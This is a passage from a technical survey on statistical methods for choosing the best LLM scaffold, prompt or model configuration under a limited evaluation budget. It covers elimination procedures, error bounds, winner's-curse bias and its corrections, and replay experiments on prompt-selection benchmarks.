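The first cut is the riskiest because it uses only ten tasks. If results are independent, a given 40% scaffold ties or beats the 60% one over ten tasks with probability 0.24, and about half of those cases are ties. Since four scaffolds survive the cut, the evaluator loses the best one only if at least four others finish ahead of it after random tie-breaking, which happens about 14% of the time. The first cut of successive rejects drops a single scaffold after 14 tasks and loses the best one only about 1% of the time, although six more cuts follow.

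Over all three rounds, halving picks a wrong scaffold about 30% of the time if each cut uses only the results of its own round. Pooling all results so far lowers this to about 25%. If the evaluator instead split the 240 runs equally, giving each scaffold 30 tasks, she would pick a wrong one about 32% of the time. Halving therefore improves the choice only modestly in this example. The improvement comes from moving runs to the finalists, and it grows when the pool contains many clearly weak candidates.

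These figures assume independent results, and running the scaffolds on the same tasks improves them. With a correlation of 0.6 between a 60% and a 40% scaffold, the chance that the weaker one ties or beats the stronger one over ten tasks falls from 24% to 13%. The weaker scaffold is strictly ahead only about 2% of the time, and the remaining cases are ties. *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs* applies this to successive rejects by testing all candidates on the same questions and comparing them in pairs. The method's guarantee improves as the candidates' answers become more alike, and it has no parameter to tune.

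The dropped scaffolds' scores tend to underestimate their success rates. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) proves that sequential halving biases downwards the recorded average of every candidate it does not select. When halving drops a candidate after an unlucky start, no later results can correct its average.

### When the bounds give no information

For sequential halving, the chance of picking a wrong candidate is at most

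3 · log₂K · e^(−B/(8·H₂·log₂K)).

At 240 runs, the halving bound is about 8.6 for the running example, and the successive-rejects bound is about 17. A probability cannot exceed 1, so neither bound is informative at this budget. The successive-rejects bound drops below 1 only at about 1,490 runs and falls to 5% at about 2,800. The halving bound falls to 5% at about 24,900. All three of these run counts are above the 800 that exhaustive testing takes.

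A bound above 1 is not evidence that a procedure fails. At 240 runs, halving finds the best scaffold about 70% of the time, even though the theorem's bound on the chance of error is above 1. The bounds are loose because their proofs add up the chances of many overlapping errors and bound each chance with Hoeffding's inequality. For a 20-point gap and ten tasks, that inequality gives an upper limit of 67% on an error whose true chance is 24%.

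Exhaustive testing doesn't reach 5% error here either, because it has an 8% chance of ranking the 50% scaffold above the 60% one when results are independent. To reach 5% with any procedure, an evaluator needs more tasks or results that correlate across scaffolds.

The bounds are also a poor guide to which procedure is better. Sequential halving has the better bound for enormous pools, and Karnin and colleagues describe its gap from the lower bound as only doubly logarithmic. But its bound has an extra factor of 8 in the exponent. With the same H₂ and a target error of 5%, the halving bound becomes better only at about 10²⁰ candidates.

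H₂ grows out of proportion when the runner-up is nearly as good as the best, just as the sum of 1/Δₖ² does: with a 59% runner-up it is 20,000 instead of 200. *Revisiting Simple Regret* removes this oddity for sequential halving by bounding the chance that the chosen candidate is more than ε below the best. The hardness becomes

H₂(ε) = (1/g(ε/2)) · the largest value of i/Δᵢ² among candidates more than ε below the best,

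where g(x) is the number of candidates within x of the best. Only clearly bad candidates count towards the maximum, and having several good ones makes the problem easier because any of them will do. With the runner-up at 59% and ε at 5 points, H₂(ε) is 100. The evaluator doesn't have to choose ε before the test, since the procedure never uses it.

The same analysis shows that halving's expected simple regret is at most of the order of √(K/B) in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. For 240 runs and eight scaffolds, √(K/B) is already 18 points before any constants, so this bound too mainly describes how regret shrinks as the budget grows. A budget of 240 runs is too small for a meaningful guarantee, which the paper notes is also true of many applications, such as a magazine's cartoon caption contest.

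### UCB-E

Audibert and colleagues also proposed UCB-E, which never formally drops anyone. It uses the same kind of index as the UCB algorithm, but with a much larger bonus for uncertainty. After running each candidate once, the evaluator gives every next run to the candidate with the highest

average score + √(a/s),

where s is the number of runs that candidate has had and a is a constant she sets. When the budget is gone, she picks the candidate with the best average.

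A larger a means more exploration. If a is of order ln B, the procedure is essentially ordinary UCB. As a grows without limit, UCB-E turns into equal allocation. The proof covers values up to

a = (25/36) · (B − K)/H₁,

where H₁ is the sum of 1/Δₖ² over all candidates, with the best one counted as if it had the runner-up's gap. At that value, the probability of error is at most

2BK · e^(−(B − K)/(18·H₁)).

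In the running example, H₁ is 100 + 100 + 150 = 350. At 240 runs, the formula gives a = 0.46. If every scaffold scored at its true rate, the best would receive about 170 runs, the runner-up about 20 and each 40% scaffold about 7. The error bound is even looser than the others and falls to 5% only at about 109,000 runs.

In practice, a is hard to set because it depends on H₁, which depends on the unknown gaps. If the evaluator overestimates H₁, she sets a too low, and UCB-E, like ordinary UCB, may abandon the best scaffold after a few early failures. If she underestimates H₁, UCB-E gives weak scaffolds runs that she needs for separating the strong ones. Audibert and colleagues tried estimating the hardness during the search, using the points at which successive rejects would have made its cuts. With its main constant set to 1, this adaptive version beat successive rejects in all their simulations,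 including one they designed to make the adaptive version fail, but they could not prove a guarantee for it.

Those simulations used 4 to 30 pass-or-fail arms and, in most cases, a budget about equal to H₁. Successive rejects did substantially better than both equal allocation and the Hoeffding race in every simulation. The results suggest using H₁ as a rough budget, and by that measure 240 runs is somewhat low when H₁ is 350.

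UCB-E also has no rule for stopping when further runs are pointless. In Xie and colleagues' comparison of methods for language models, it continues until the budget allows no further evaluation or it has collected every result.

### Continuous rejection and open-ended budgets

Successive rejects wastes runs on hopeless candidates. Even if a scaffold has failed all of its first 20 tasks and the others have passed half of theirs, the evaluator has to keep testing it until the next cut. Audibert and colleagues recognised this and said their procedure might be "too static".

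The continuous rejects procedure in *Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (Wang, Tzeng and Proutiere, 2023) can cut a candidate after any run. It compares the observed gaps between the surviving candidates with a threshold that it updates throughout the search, so a large gap can trigger an early cut and a small one lets the candidate stay longer. This resembles a race, but the thresholds depend on the remaining budget instead of a preset error level.

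Wang and colleagues improve the known guarantee for successive rejects, then prove a better error rate for continuous rejects. Continuous rejects also performs better in their simulations. The proof is difficult because the evaluator's early results determine how many runs each candidate gets, and those run counts affect how reliable the averages are. The improved guarantees describe the limit of very large budgets, so they are a reason to try continuous rejects at 240 runs but don't establish how well it will perform with that budget.

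All the schedules above require the evaluator to know her budget at the start. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) describes a version of halving that avoids this. She runs the smallest possible complete tournament, then repeats it for as long as she has runs left, pooling all earlier results. With eight scaffolds, one tournament takes 24 runs: one task for each of the eight, two for each of the remaining four, and four for each of the last two. Every scaffold enters each new tournament, so one that was unlucky at the start gets another chance, but weak scaffolds also use up runs every time.

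A pool can also be too large to run each candidate even once, as with a thousand machine-written prompts and 240 runs. *Revisiting Simple Regret* handles this by applying halving to random subsets of the pool, starting with small subsets and moving to larger ones. This makes sense only if the evaluator will accept any good candidate, because she never tests most of the pool.

### The price of not knowing how hard the problem is

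Researchers long expected some fixed-budget procedure to achieve an error probability of about e^(−B/H) on every problem, where H is the sum of 1/Δₖ² over all candidates but the best. Fixed-confidence procedures do the equivalent, without anyone telling them H. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* proves that no fixed-budget procedure can. For large enough budgets, every procedure has at least one problem on which its error probability is at least

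(1/6) · e^(−400·B/(ln K · H)).

The extra ln K in the exponent arises because H is unknown. Ignoring constants, a procedure that has to work on every problem needs about ln K times as many runs on the worst one as it would if H were given. Successive rejects needs more runs by a factor of this same order, so no other procedure can improve on it across all problems by more than a constant factor.

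Carpentier and Locatelli prove this with K closely related problems. In the base problem, candidate 1 passes half its tasks and every other candidate passes fewer. Each other problem changes one candidate, raising its success rate from below 50% to the same distance above, so that it becomes the best. On the base problem, any procedure that divides a fixed budget among the candidates must give at least one of them fewer runs than the problem that changes that candidate would require. If the evaluator is facing that problem, her results can easily look like results from the base problem, and she then wrongly picks candidate 1. She runs this risk even if she knows all K problems in full but not which one she faces.

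The theorem does not rule out good performance on a particular pool. *On Best-Arm Identification with a Fixed Budget in Non-Parametric Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) points out that it concerns a single problem from a known collection, whereas some lower bounds hold for every problem. Carpentier and Locatelli leave open whether some procedure could avoid the extra factor on collections where all the problems are about equally hard. The best achievable error for each individual problem is also unknown, according to Wang and colleagues.

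The theorem's numbers have no practical use in a real evaluation. With eight candidates, its conditions require about 7,000 runs, and it then guarantees only that the error is at least about 10⁻⁸³¹. The theorem matters because it rules out a procedure that adapts to every problem without any penalty. Improvements have to come from extra information, such as correlations between candidates or a good guess at the gaps.

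### Rare successes

The running example suits early elimination because success rates of 40% to 60% produce informative results on nearly every task. Success rates on the hardest tasks in a capability evaluation may be much lower. A scaffold that succeeds 5% of the time has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, of failing all ten runs.

Suppose one scaffold in a pool of eight has a 5% success rate and the other seven never succeed. In six cases out of ten, all eight have a score of zero at the first cut of halving. The evaluator then keeps four at random and drops the working scaffold half the time, so the overall probability of losing it at the first cut is 0.30. The table gives the probability that the working scaffold is the final choice, assuming that the evaluator pools all results and breaks ties at random.

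| Procedure | Runs | Chance of choosing the 5% scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential halving | 240 | 64% |
| Successive rejects | 236 | 73% |
| Equal allocation | 240 | 81% |
| Exhaustive testing | 800 | 99% |

Here equal allocation beats both elimination procedures with the same budget, because a single success identifies the working scaffold, which therefore needs enough runs to produce one. Halving gives every scaffold only ten runs before the first cut. In the 36% of cases where halving selects the wrong scaffold, the evaluator is left with one that never succeeds and may conclude that the model cannot do the tasks.

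H₂ overstates the difficulty of this pool. The gaps are all 5 points, so H₂ is 8/0.0025 = 3,200, and under the successive-rejects bound, reaching 5% error would take about 45,000 runs. Equal allocation reaches it with fewer than 500. The bounds treat all scores as if they varied as much as a coin toss, but the scores of a scaffold that never succeeds don't vary at all. Audibert and colleagues list, as an open question, how to define a hardness measure that accounts for variance.

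### Making early cuts safer

The most direct remedy is to require a minimum number of runs before the first cut. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from a scaffold with a 5% success rate, the evaluator needs 59 runs, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. For eight scaffolds, this comes to 472 runs, nearly twice the budget of 240. A scaffold with a 1% success rate would need 299 runs, more than a benchmark of 100 tasks can provide without repeats. The evaluator can calculate the minimum before she starts. If she cares about success rates as low as p, it is about 3/p runs per candidate.

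She can also make smaller cuts, as successive rejects does. *On Sequential Elimination Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2016) treats successive rejects and halving as members of one family, which differ in how many candidates they drop each round and how they split the budget between rounds. An evaluator who expects rare successes can choose a member with a long first round and small early cuts. The finalists then get fewer runs, which makes it harder to tell two good scaffolds apart. In the example, the last two scaffolds get 53 tasks each under successive rejects, compared with 70 under halving.

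Another option is to keep every candidate that ties with the last one to qualify. This helps a lot when scaffolds run on the same tasks and their results correlate, because most early upsets are then ties. The drawback is that the evaluator can't know in advance how many runs she will need. In the rare-success pool, the seven useless scaffolds always tie at zero, so the rule never eliminates any scaffold. Each of the eight scaffolds runs 30 tasks before the 240 runs are used up, which is the same as equal allocation and has the same 81% chance of success. This is the best of the 240-run results, but it comes without the savings that elimination was supposed to bring.

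Easier proxy tasks produce more successes to compare. If the same scaffolds pass 60% and 40% of a simpler set of tasks, ten or twenty runs give useful evidence about which is better on that set. Partial credit for intermediate steps has a similar effect. But both methods measure something other than success on the hard tasks. A scaffold with careful planning and error-checking may have no advantage on short tasks that a plain one already solves, yet be the only one that works on hard tasks. If the scaffolds rank differently on the two sets, running more proxy tasks makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong choice.

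She can limit that risk by using the proxies to remove only scaffolds that plainly malfunction, for example by failing to call their tools, and dividing the remaining runs equally among the other scaffolds on the hard tasks. If she uses 40 proxy runs to remove four of the eight scaffolds, she can run each of the other four on 50 hard tasks within the same budget. If the 5% scaffold is still included, its chance of at least one success rises to 92%.

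## How selection raises or lowers the reported score

Once the evaluator has chosen a scaffold, she has to report a score for the model. Let S be that score, and let M be the highest true success rate that anyone could get from the model with a single method at the same run length. As before, μ₁ is the true rate of the best candidate in the pool and μⱼ is the true rate of the one she chose. The error in her report has three parts:

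S − M = (S − μⱼ) − (μ₁ − μⱼ) − (M − μ₁).

The error in measuring the chosen candidate is S − μⱼ. If she computes S from the runs she used for choosing, this error is usually positive on average, an upward bias called the winner's curse. The simple regret, μ₁ − μⱼ, is above zero if she dropped the best candidate or ranked it too low at the end. The shortfall, M − μ₁, is how far the pool's best candidate falls short of methods nobody tried. Simple regret and the shortfall can't be negative, so they can lower the reported score but never raise it.

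A held-out set removes the winner's curse. If the evaluator runs the chosen scaffold on new tasks, S − μⱼ is zero on average over the task samples she might have drawn. But she still has the same scaffold from the same pool, so the simple regret and the shortfall are unchanged. A held-out score therefore underestimates M on average, unless the regret and the shortfall are both zero. It is also noisy, with a standard error of about 7 points for 50 held-out tasks and a true rate of 60%.

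The shortfall can be much larger than the other two. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one type of software flaw at first and 71% with a new scaffold.

### The size of the winner's curse

Suppose all eight scaffolds have a true success rate of 50%, and the evaluator tests each on 75 tasks with independent outcomes. Each score has a standard error of √(0.25/75), or 5.8 percentage points. The largest of eight independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score averages about 50 + 1.42 × 5.8, or 58%. Simple regret is zero because the scaffolds are equally good, but the winner's curse makes the reported score about eight points too high on average. The selected scaffold would average 50%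 on a held-out set.

The evaluator holds out new tasks so that selection doesn't bias her estimate, and she would need them even if the model could not learn anything from the old ones. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) notes that the bias from choosing prompts is not overfitting in the usual sense, because the model's weights never change.

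Running more tasks per scaffold reduces the bias, which falls from eight points to four with 300 tasks each. Comparing more candidates increases it, to about 13 points with 50 equal scaffolds and 75 tasks each. Running the scaffolds on the same tasks also reduces the bias, because an easy sample of tasks raises all the scores together and has little effect on which scaffold wins. If the scaffolds' results have a correlation of 0.6, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − 0.6), which lowers it from eight points to about five.

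The bias is also smaller when one option is clearly better than the others. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied the same effect in business decisions, where a firm estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate. They call the average difference between the winner's estimate and its true value the expected disappointment. With three options of equal value, it is 0.85 standard errors. When the true values are one standard error apart, it is 0.54 standard errors, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected from 0.22 after finding a mistake in their simulation. The disappointment becomes negligible only when the options are about three standard errors apart, which is a gap of 17 points for scaffolds tested on 75 tasks each.

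The bias grows if the evaluator reuses the same tasks over many rounds of selection. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and kept any version that scored better on a small selection set. When the selection set had only 16 items, the final selection score was between 13 and 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 other items. A selection set of 256 items reduced the excess to between 1 and 5 points, roughly the fourfold drop expected from sixteen times as many items. Comparing the first and last instructions on 64 fresh items removed the average bias in the reported gain, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

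The evaluator also has to avoid using the held-out items to choose a prompt or scaffold. If she tests three equally good finalists on them and reports the best score, that score will again be too high, by an average of 0.85 standard errors.

### When false elimination outweighs the winner's curse

With exhaustive testing in the running example, the two errors almost cancel, so the average reported score is close to the best scaffold's true rate of 60%. If the results are independent, the winner's score is on average about one point above the chosen scaffold's true rate. That true rate is on average about one point below the best scaffold's, because she sometimes picks the wrong one.

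False elimination dominates in the rare-success pool, where one scaffold succeeds 5% of the time and the other seven never do. Under sequential halving with 240 runs, the evaluator ends up with the working scaffold 64% of the time. She then reports 5.5% on average over its 70 tasks, slightly too high. In the other 36% of cases, she reports zero. Her average report is 3.6%, which breaks down as

3.6 ≈ 5 + 0.35 − 1.8,

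where 0.35 points is the winner's curse and 1.8 is the simple regret. False elimination costs about five times as much as the winner's curse adds.

A held-out set would lower the average reported score further, to 3.2%. Using a held-out set is still reasonable, because in a real evaluation the evaluator doesn't know the size of either error and so can't rely on one error to offset the other.

### Averages from adaptively collected data

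A racing or elimination procedure uses the results so far to decide which candidates to keep running, and this biases their averages even before the evaluator picks a winner. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove that every candidate's average is too low in expectation, or at best unbiased, under two conditions. The first is that better results never make the procedure less likely to run a candidate again. The second is that when a candidate is passed over, its results don't affect which other candidate is run instead. UCB-type algorithms meet both conditions.

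Their smallest example has two scaffolds and three runs. Each scaffold tries one task, and the one with the better result gets the third run, with ties going to scaffold 1. The bias in scaffold 1's average is

−½ · μ₁(1 − μ₁) · μ₂,

where μ₁ and μ₂ here are the true rates of scaffolds 1 and 2. If both are 50%, the bias is −6.25 points, and it is the same for scaffold 2. The bias comes from what happens after a failure. When scaffold 1 fails and scaffold 2 passes, scaffold 1's record stays at zero. When scaffold 1 does well at first, it gets another run, which on average brings its score back down towards 50%. Good luck gets diluted and bad luck doesn't.

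Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, call that paper's title misleading for practitioners, because the theorem covers only an arm fixed in advance and a stopping time fixed in advance. They separate three kinds of adaptivity. Giving more runs to candidates that are doing well pushes the averages down. Stopping the evaluation because results are good pushes them up, and so does choosing which candidate to report because its results are good. For a candidate fixed in advance, the bias is

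−Cov(average, number of runs) / (expected number of runs).

It is negative if high averages go with many runs and positive if they go with few.

Early stopping can produce a large upward bias. Suppose an evaluator runs a scaffold until its first success and then reports the success rate. If the true rate is μ, Shin and colleagues give the expected reported rate as μ · ln(1/μ) / (1 − μ). For a true rate of 5%, this is about 16%, more than three times too high. The success does still prove that the model can solve such a task.

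When all three kinds of adaptivity are present, the net bias can be positive or negative. Shin and colleagues prove that it is positive for the arm reported by lil'UCB, a version of UCB for best-arm identification that stops once one arm has received a large enough share of the pulls. They leave open whether this holds for other best-arm algorithms. In the rare-success example, halving also overstates the chosen scaffold's score, by 0.35 points.

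The scores of dropped candidates are too low for the reason that Nie and colleagues identified. For example, an evaluator might drop a scaffold with a true pass rate of 60% if it passes fewer than five of its first ten tasks, and otherwise run it on 20 more. She would drop it 17% of the time, and its score in those cases would average 36%. When it survives, its score over all 30 tasks would average 62%. The average over both cases is 57%, so the bias is only about −3 points overall but −24 points when the scaffold is dropped.

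The same rule also understates the scores of scaffolds that are rightly dropped. A scaffold with a true success rate of 40% averages 30% when the evaluator drops it. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) points out that the scores at the top of a published ranking are biased upwards and those at the bottom downwards. A published comparison between a winning scaffold and the ones it eliminated therefore tends to exaggerate the improvement. If an evaluator later wonders whether she dropped a scaffold too soon, she should test it on new tasks rather than rely on its last score.

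### Correcting the winner's score

When tasks are scarce, keeping some aside for the final score makes it more likely that the evaluator chooses a worse scaffold. If the evaluator in the running example uses 50 of her 100 tasks to choose and keeps the rest for the final score, the chance that the 50% scaffold outscores the 60% one rises from 8% to about 16%. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, found a similar effect in simulations based on a 13-site job-training trial. Choosing the best site on half the data lowered the average benefit at the chosen site by more than a quarter.

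One proposal is to correct the winner's score using the same data that selected it. The correction accounts for the fact that the winner had to score higher than the runner-up. If the scores are independent and approximately normal, then given the other scores, the winner's score follows a normal distribution with everything below the runner-up's score cut off. The corrected estimate is the true rate for which the observed score would be the median of that cut-off distribution. This estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low.

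The table applies this to scaffolds tested on 75 tasks each, with a standard error of 5.8 points.

| Winner's lead | Winner | Runner-up | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task | 58.7% | 57.3% | 42% |
| 3 tasks | 60.0% | 56.0% | 56% |
| 10 tasks | 66.7% | 53.3% | 67% |

The correction barely changes the score of a scaffold that leads by ten tasks, because it would almost certainly have won anyway. If the lead is only one task, the corrected estimate is far below both observed scores, because the winner looks much like a weak scaffold that got extremely lucky, and the method can't determine how weak. *Valuing Winners* (2026) warns that the confidence interval can become infinitely long when the best options are close.

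Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid method for most purposes. It combines the correction with an interval wide enough to cover all the candidates at once, which limits how far the estimate can move. For eight scaffolds and 75 tasks, the wide interval is about ±16 points, compared with ±11 for an ordinary one. In an application to choosing neighbourhoods by the later incomes of children who grew up there, the average estimated gain was 12.3 percentile points without correction, 10.3 with the hybrid and 8.2 with the full correction. The intervals averaged 1.1, 3.6 and 21.5 points wide, respectively.

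The hybrid method is valid on average over whichever candidate wins, but not for each possible winner separately, as the full correction is. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* that somebody who wants to know how well drug A works, after it won a trial, needs the full correction's stronger guarantee. An evaluator estimating what a model can do usually doesn't care which scaffold won, so the hybrid should be enough.

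If she does need the stronger guarantee, Bakshi and colleagues obtain it with much shorter intervals by adding some randomness to the choice. Instead of always taking the top scorer, the evaluator picks candidate k with probability proportional to

e^(Sₖ/(τσ)),

where Sₖ is its score, σ is the spread of the scores across candidates and τ controls the amount of randomness. A small τ almost always selects the top scorer. She sets the average loss in observed score that she will accept, as a multiple q of the spread, and for one winner out of K candidates τ = q/ln K keeps the loss within that limit. In their simulation, the intervals from an earlier method that always picks the top scorer were about six times as long.

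All these corrections assume that the estimates are approximately normal, with a variance that the evaluator knows or can estimate well. That is reasonable for a success rate of 50% on 75 tasks but not for 5% on 30, where the most likely results are zero, one or two successes. The correction in the table also assumes a single comparison at the end, but a scaffold that won a halving tournament also survived earlier cuts, each of which favoured scaffolds with lucky results. Nie and colleagues derive a correction for adaptively collected data, but it too requires a model of how the procedure chose each run.

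Smith and Winkler take a Bayesian approach. The evaluator starts with a prior, a distribution for how good scaffolds of this kind tend to be, and moves each score towards the prior's mean. If the prior is normal with mean m and variance v, and the score S has sampling variance s², the adjusted score is

(v·S + s²·m) / (v + s²).

Suppose the evaluator expects the scaffolds' true scores to be around 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. She would then adjust a winning score of 58% on 75 tasks down to about 53%. This is still too high if all eight scaffolds truly score 50%, because her prior allowed for real differences between them.

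The opposite error, underestimating a scaffold, is more worrying for a capability evaluation. If a scaffold's true success rate is 70%, adjusting with the same prior lowers a typical score of 70% to 59%. The adjustment removes the winner's curse on average only if the true rates follow the prior. Estimating the prior from the data helps when there are many candidates, but eight scaffolds provide little information about its shape. Andrews and colleagues found that intervals based on a normal prior could fail badly even with much more data. In their neighbourhood simulations, these intervals contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the area.

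A corrected score can also depend on how much of the data the evaluator has collected. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested PromptEval, which estimates the scores of many prompts from a partial grid of results, on prompts that an automatic tuner had already selected. The estimates were too low with few observations and approached the winner's inflated score with many. The paper's own method, SIREN, repeatedly splits the data into a part for choosing and a part for scoring, and its average error was less than a tenth of a point.

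None of these methods shows whether the evaluator chose the right scaffold. In simulations of model leaderboards, *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found that correcting the scores made them less inflated, but that nearly tied models were still hard to rank.

### Tasks that only a weaker candidate solves

So far the goal has been to find the scaffold with the highest average score, but an attacker may be able to use more than one. Suppose scaffold A reliably solves 60% of the tasks and scaffold B reliably solves 40%, including some that A never solves, which make up 15% of all tasks. A race on average scores will correctly drop B, with zero simple regret. But together the two scaffolds solve 60 + 15 = 75% of the tasks, so an evaluator who reports 60% leaves out a fifth of what the model can solve with scaffolds she already had.

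Researchers who design solvers for hard computational problems distinguish these two quantities. *ASlib* (2015), a benchmark library for choosing among algorithms, defines the single best solver as the one with the best overall performance, and the virtual best solver as a hypothetical solver that uses the best algorithm for each problem. Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues argue that judging an algorithm by its own average wrongly rewards near-copies. For example, a near-copy of A that scores 59% would outlast B in a race, although it might solve no tasks that A doesn't.

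The correlation between the scaffolds' results determines how much is at stake. For success rates of 60% and 40%, the share of tasks that only B passes is

0.16 − 0.24ρ,

where ρ is the correlation. At 0.6 it is under 2%, and dropping B costs almost nothing. In the example with 15%, the correlation is only 0.04. Paired comparisons eliminate B fastest when the correlation is high, so they save the most runs in the cases where B has little to add.

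An evaluator could race on joint coverage instead by keeping the leader and whichever candidate solves the most tasks that the leader fails. This needs more data than comparing averages, because few tasks are informative. After ten tasks, there is a 20% chance that B has not solved any task that A can't.

The main objection to joint coverage is that it picks the best method for each task after seeing the results, which a user facing a new task can't do. They would have to predict which scaffold will work, or try both and recognise a correct answer. *An Empirical Evaluation of Portfolios Approaches for solving CSPs* (2012) shows how much performance can drop when the choice has to be predicted. The virtual best solver, which uses the best solver for each problem in hindsight, solved 82.5% of a set of constraint problems, while the best off-the-shelf machine-learning classifier that had to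 choose a solver in advance reached 76.7%.

Randomness inflates joint coverage even more. Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, show that running every solver once on each problem and taking the best result overstates the performance of the virtual best solver, because the winner's curse applies to each problem separately. If eight identical scaffolds each have an independent 50% chance of passing any task, then on average 99.6% of tasks are passed by at least one of them. But a user who runs only one scaffold once per task can expect a 50% success rate, whichever scaffold they choose.

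The evaluator can check for this by running every scaffold on every task twice. She uses the first set of runs to choose a scaffold for each task and the second set to score it. This gives 50% for the eight identical scaffolds, as it should, and 75% for A and B, whose results are the same every time.

She should also compare the pair with two runs of A alone. If A has a 60% chance on every task, a second attempt raises the chance of at least one success to 84%, and B may be unnecessary, but if A always solves the same 60% of tasks, repeating it gains nothing. *Algorithm Portfolio Design* (2013) found cases in which several copies of one randomised algorithm did better than a mixture of two, even though neither algorithm was better throughout.

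Whether 60% or 75% is the right figure depends on what the attacker can check. Someone trying to break into a computer can see whether an attempt worked and switch to B when A fails, so the right figure is 75%, the success rate within two runs, one with each scaffold. An attacker who can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one and doesn't know which scaffold suits the task can do no better than use A every time, which makes 60% the right figure.

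## Experiments on prompts and model configurations

The error bounds for racing and elimination are too loose to be useful at the budgets of real evaluations, so the evidence for these procedures comes mainly from experiments. Since 2024, researchers have tested them on prompts, models, and configurations that combine a model with a prompt and other settings. The reported savings range from 44% to about 99% of the evaluations. The largest savings come from benchmarks with around a thousand questions, where 1% of the evaluations still provides a lot of data.

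### Replaying recorded answers

In most of these experiments, the researchers run every candidate on every item once and store the scores in a table, with a row for each candidate and a column for each item. They then replay a selection procedure on the table, looking up stored scores instead of querying the model. The candidate with the best average over its whole row counts as the true winner, and the researchers record how often the procedure picks it after using a given share of the table. A replay takes very little compute, so they can repeat it hundreds of times in different random orders and test several procedures on the same data.

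In a replay, unlike a live evaluation, exhaustive testing has already shown which candidate scores highest, but that candidate may not be the best. If a prompt passes half of 784 questions, its score has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the top scorer among 205 such prompts may rank first by luck. Each cell also holds a single stored answer, so a replay leaves out the variation an evaluator would see if she ran the same candidate twice on the same task.

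A less obvious problem is that both groups tuned their methods on the same data they used to test them. Zhou and colleagues set the exploration constant of UCB-E to the value that did best across all their tables. Xie and colleagues chose their batch sizes and the penalty they assigned to each run after sensitivity studies on the same benchmarks. An evaluator with a new pool has no finished table to tune on, so she will probably get somewhat worse results.

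### Elimination with five runs per prompt

Shi and colleagues ran an early test on prompts with TRIPLE, their framework for applying fixed-budget procedures to prompt selection. For each task, a language model wrote 30 prompts, and each procedure had 150 runs, an average of five per prompt, to choose one. Shi and colleagues then measured the chosen prompt's accuracy on test questions, averaged over 20 repetitions.

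On 12 tasks with GPT-3.5, sequential halving led to 15% higher accuracy than equal allocation, and continuous rejects led to 12% higher accuracy. With Llama 2, the gains were 15% and 16%. The gains over ordinary UCB were smaller, between 3% and 7%. These gains are all relative, so if equal allocation finds a prompt that scores 60%, a 15% gain means a score of 69%.

With this budget, halving has five rounds of 30 runs. It tests each prompt on one question in the first round, then drops half the prompts based on that result. Equal allocation provides little more information about each prompt, because after five questions the score of a prompt with a 50% success rate has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Halving compensates for its nearly random first cut by giving each of the last two prompts 28 runs in total.

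The advantage shrinks as the budget grows. With ten runs per prompt, the prompts that continuous rejects found were 9.7% better than those found by equal allocation. With 30, all the methods performed about the same, and Shi and colleagues conclude that 30 runs per prompt were enough for each method to find the best prompt. The evaluator in the running example also has 30 runs per candidate (240 runs for eight scaffolds), and halving improved her choice only modestly.

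The 12 tasks come from a set of 47. The main comparison leaves out tasks on which every prompt scored near zero or near 100%. This makes sense for ordinary prompt selection, because such tasks can't separate the methods. But it also removes a case that is important for capability evaluations. When successes are rare across the pool of prompts, equal allocation can beat elimination.

Shi and colleagues also tried choosing among 150 prompts with only 100 runs, too few to test each prompt once. They converted every prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that results for one prompt could inform estimates for similar ones. One variant grouped the prompts into clusters, looked for the best cluster, and then chose a prompt within it. Another trained a function to predict a prompt's score from its embedding. With GPT-3.5, these variants beat a Bayesian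 optimisation method that also used embeddings by 21% and 28%. Both rely on similarly worded prompts getting similar scores. That is plausible for prompts from one generator, but two scaffolds with nearly identical code can behave differently if one has a bug.

When Shi and colleagues replaced equal allocation with continuous rejects in an existing pipeline, the average score rose on all 12 tasks, by 1 to 24 points. In a second pipeline, which had used UCB, continuous rejects did better on nine tasks, equally well on one and slightly worse on two.

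### How much of the table a search needs

Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, BanditEval, consists of six tables. Two cover different prompts for one small model (Mistral-7B or Tulu-7B). The other four cover different models, and two of those also vary the sampling settings. Zhou and colleagues replayed UCB-E 50 times on each table, along with a version that predicts untested scores. For the baselines, they chose runs at random, ignoring earlier results.

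The last column of the table below gives each problem's difficulty as a single gap. If every other candidate trailed the best one by that amount, the sum of 1/Δₖ² would be the same as it is with the actual gaps.

| Table | Candidates | Items | Equivalent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, prompts | 205 | 784 | 4.4 points |
| PIQA, prompts | 177 | 1,546 | 5.2 points |
| GSM8K, models | 122 | 1,000 | 7.7 points |
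| PIQA, models | 103 | 1,000 | 10 points |
| AlpacaEval without GPT-4 Turbo | 153 | 805 | 18 points |
| AlpacaEval | 154 | 805 | 40 points |

GPT-4 Turbo scores the AlpacaEval answers and is also the clear winner among the models, so Zhou and colleagues made a version without it. On that version, their two procedures found the best model in every replay after using 8% of the table, while the baselines needed 80% to 90%.

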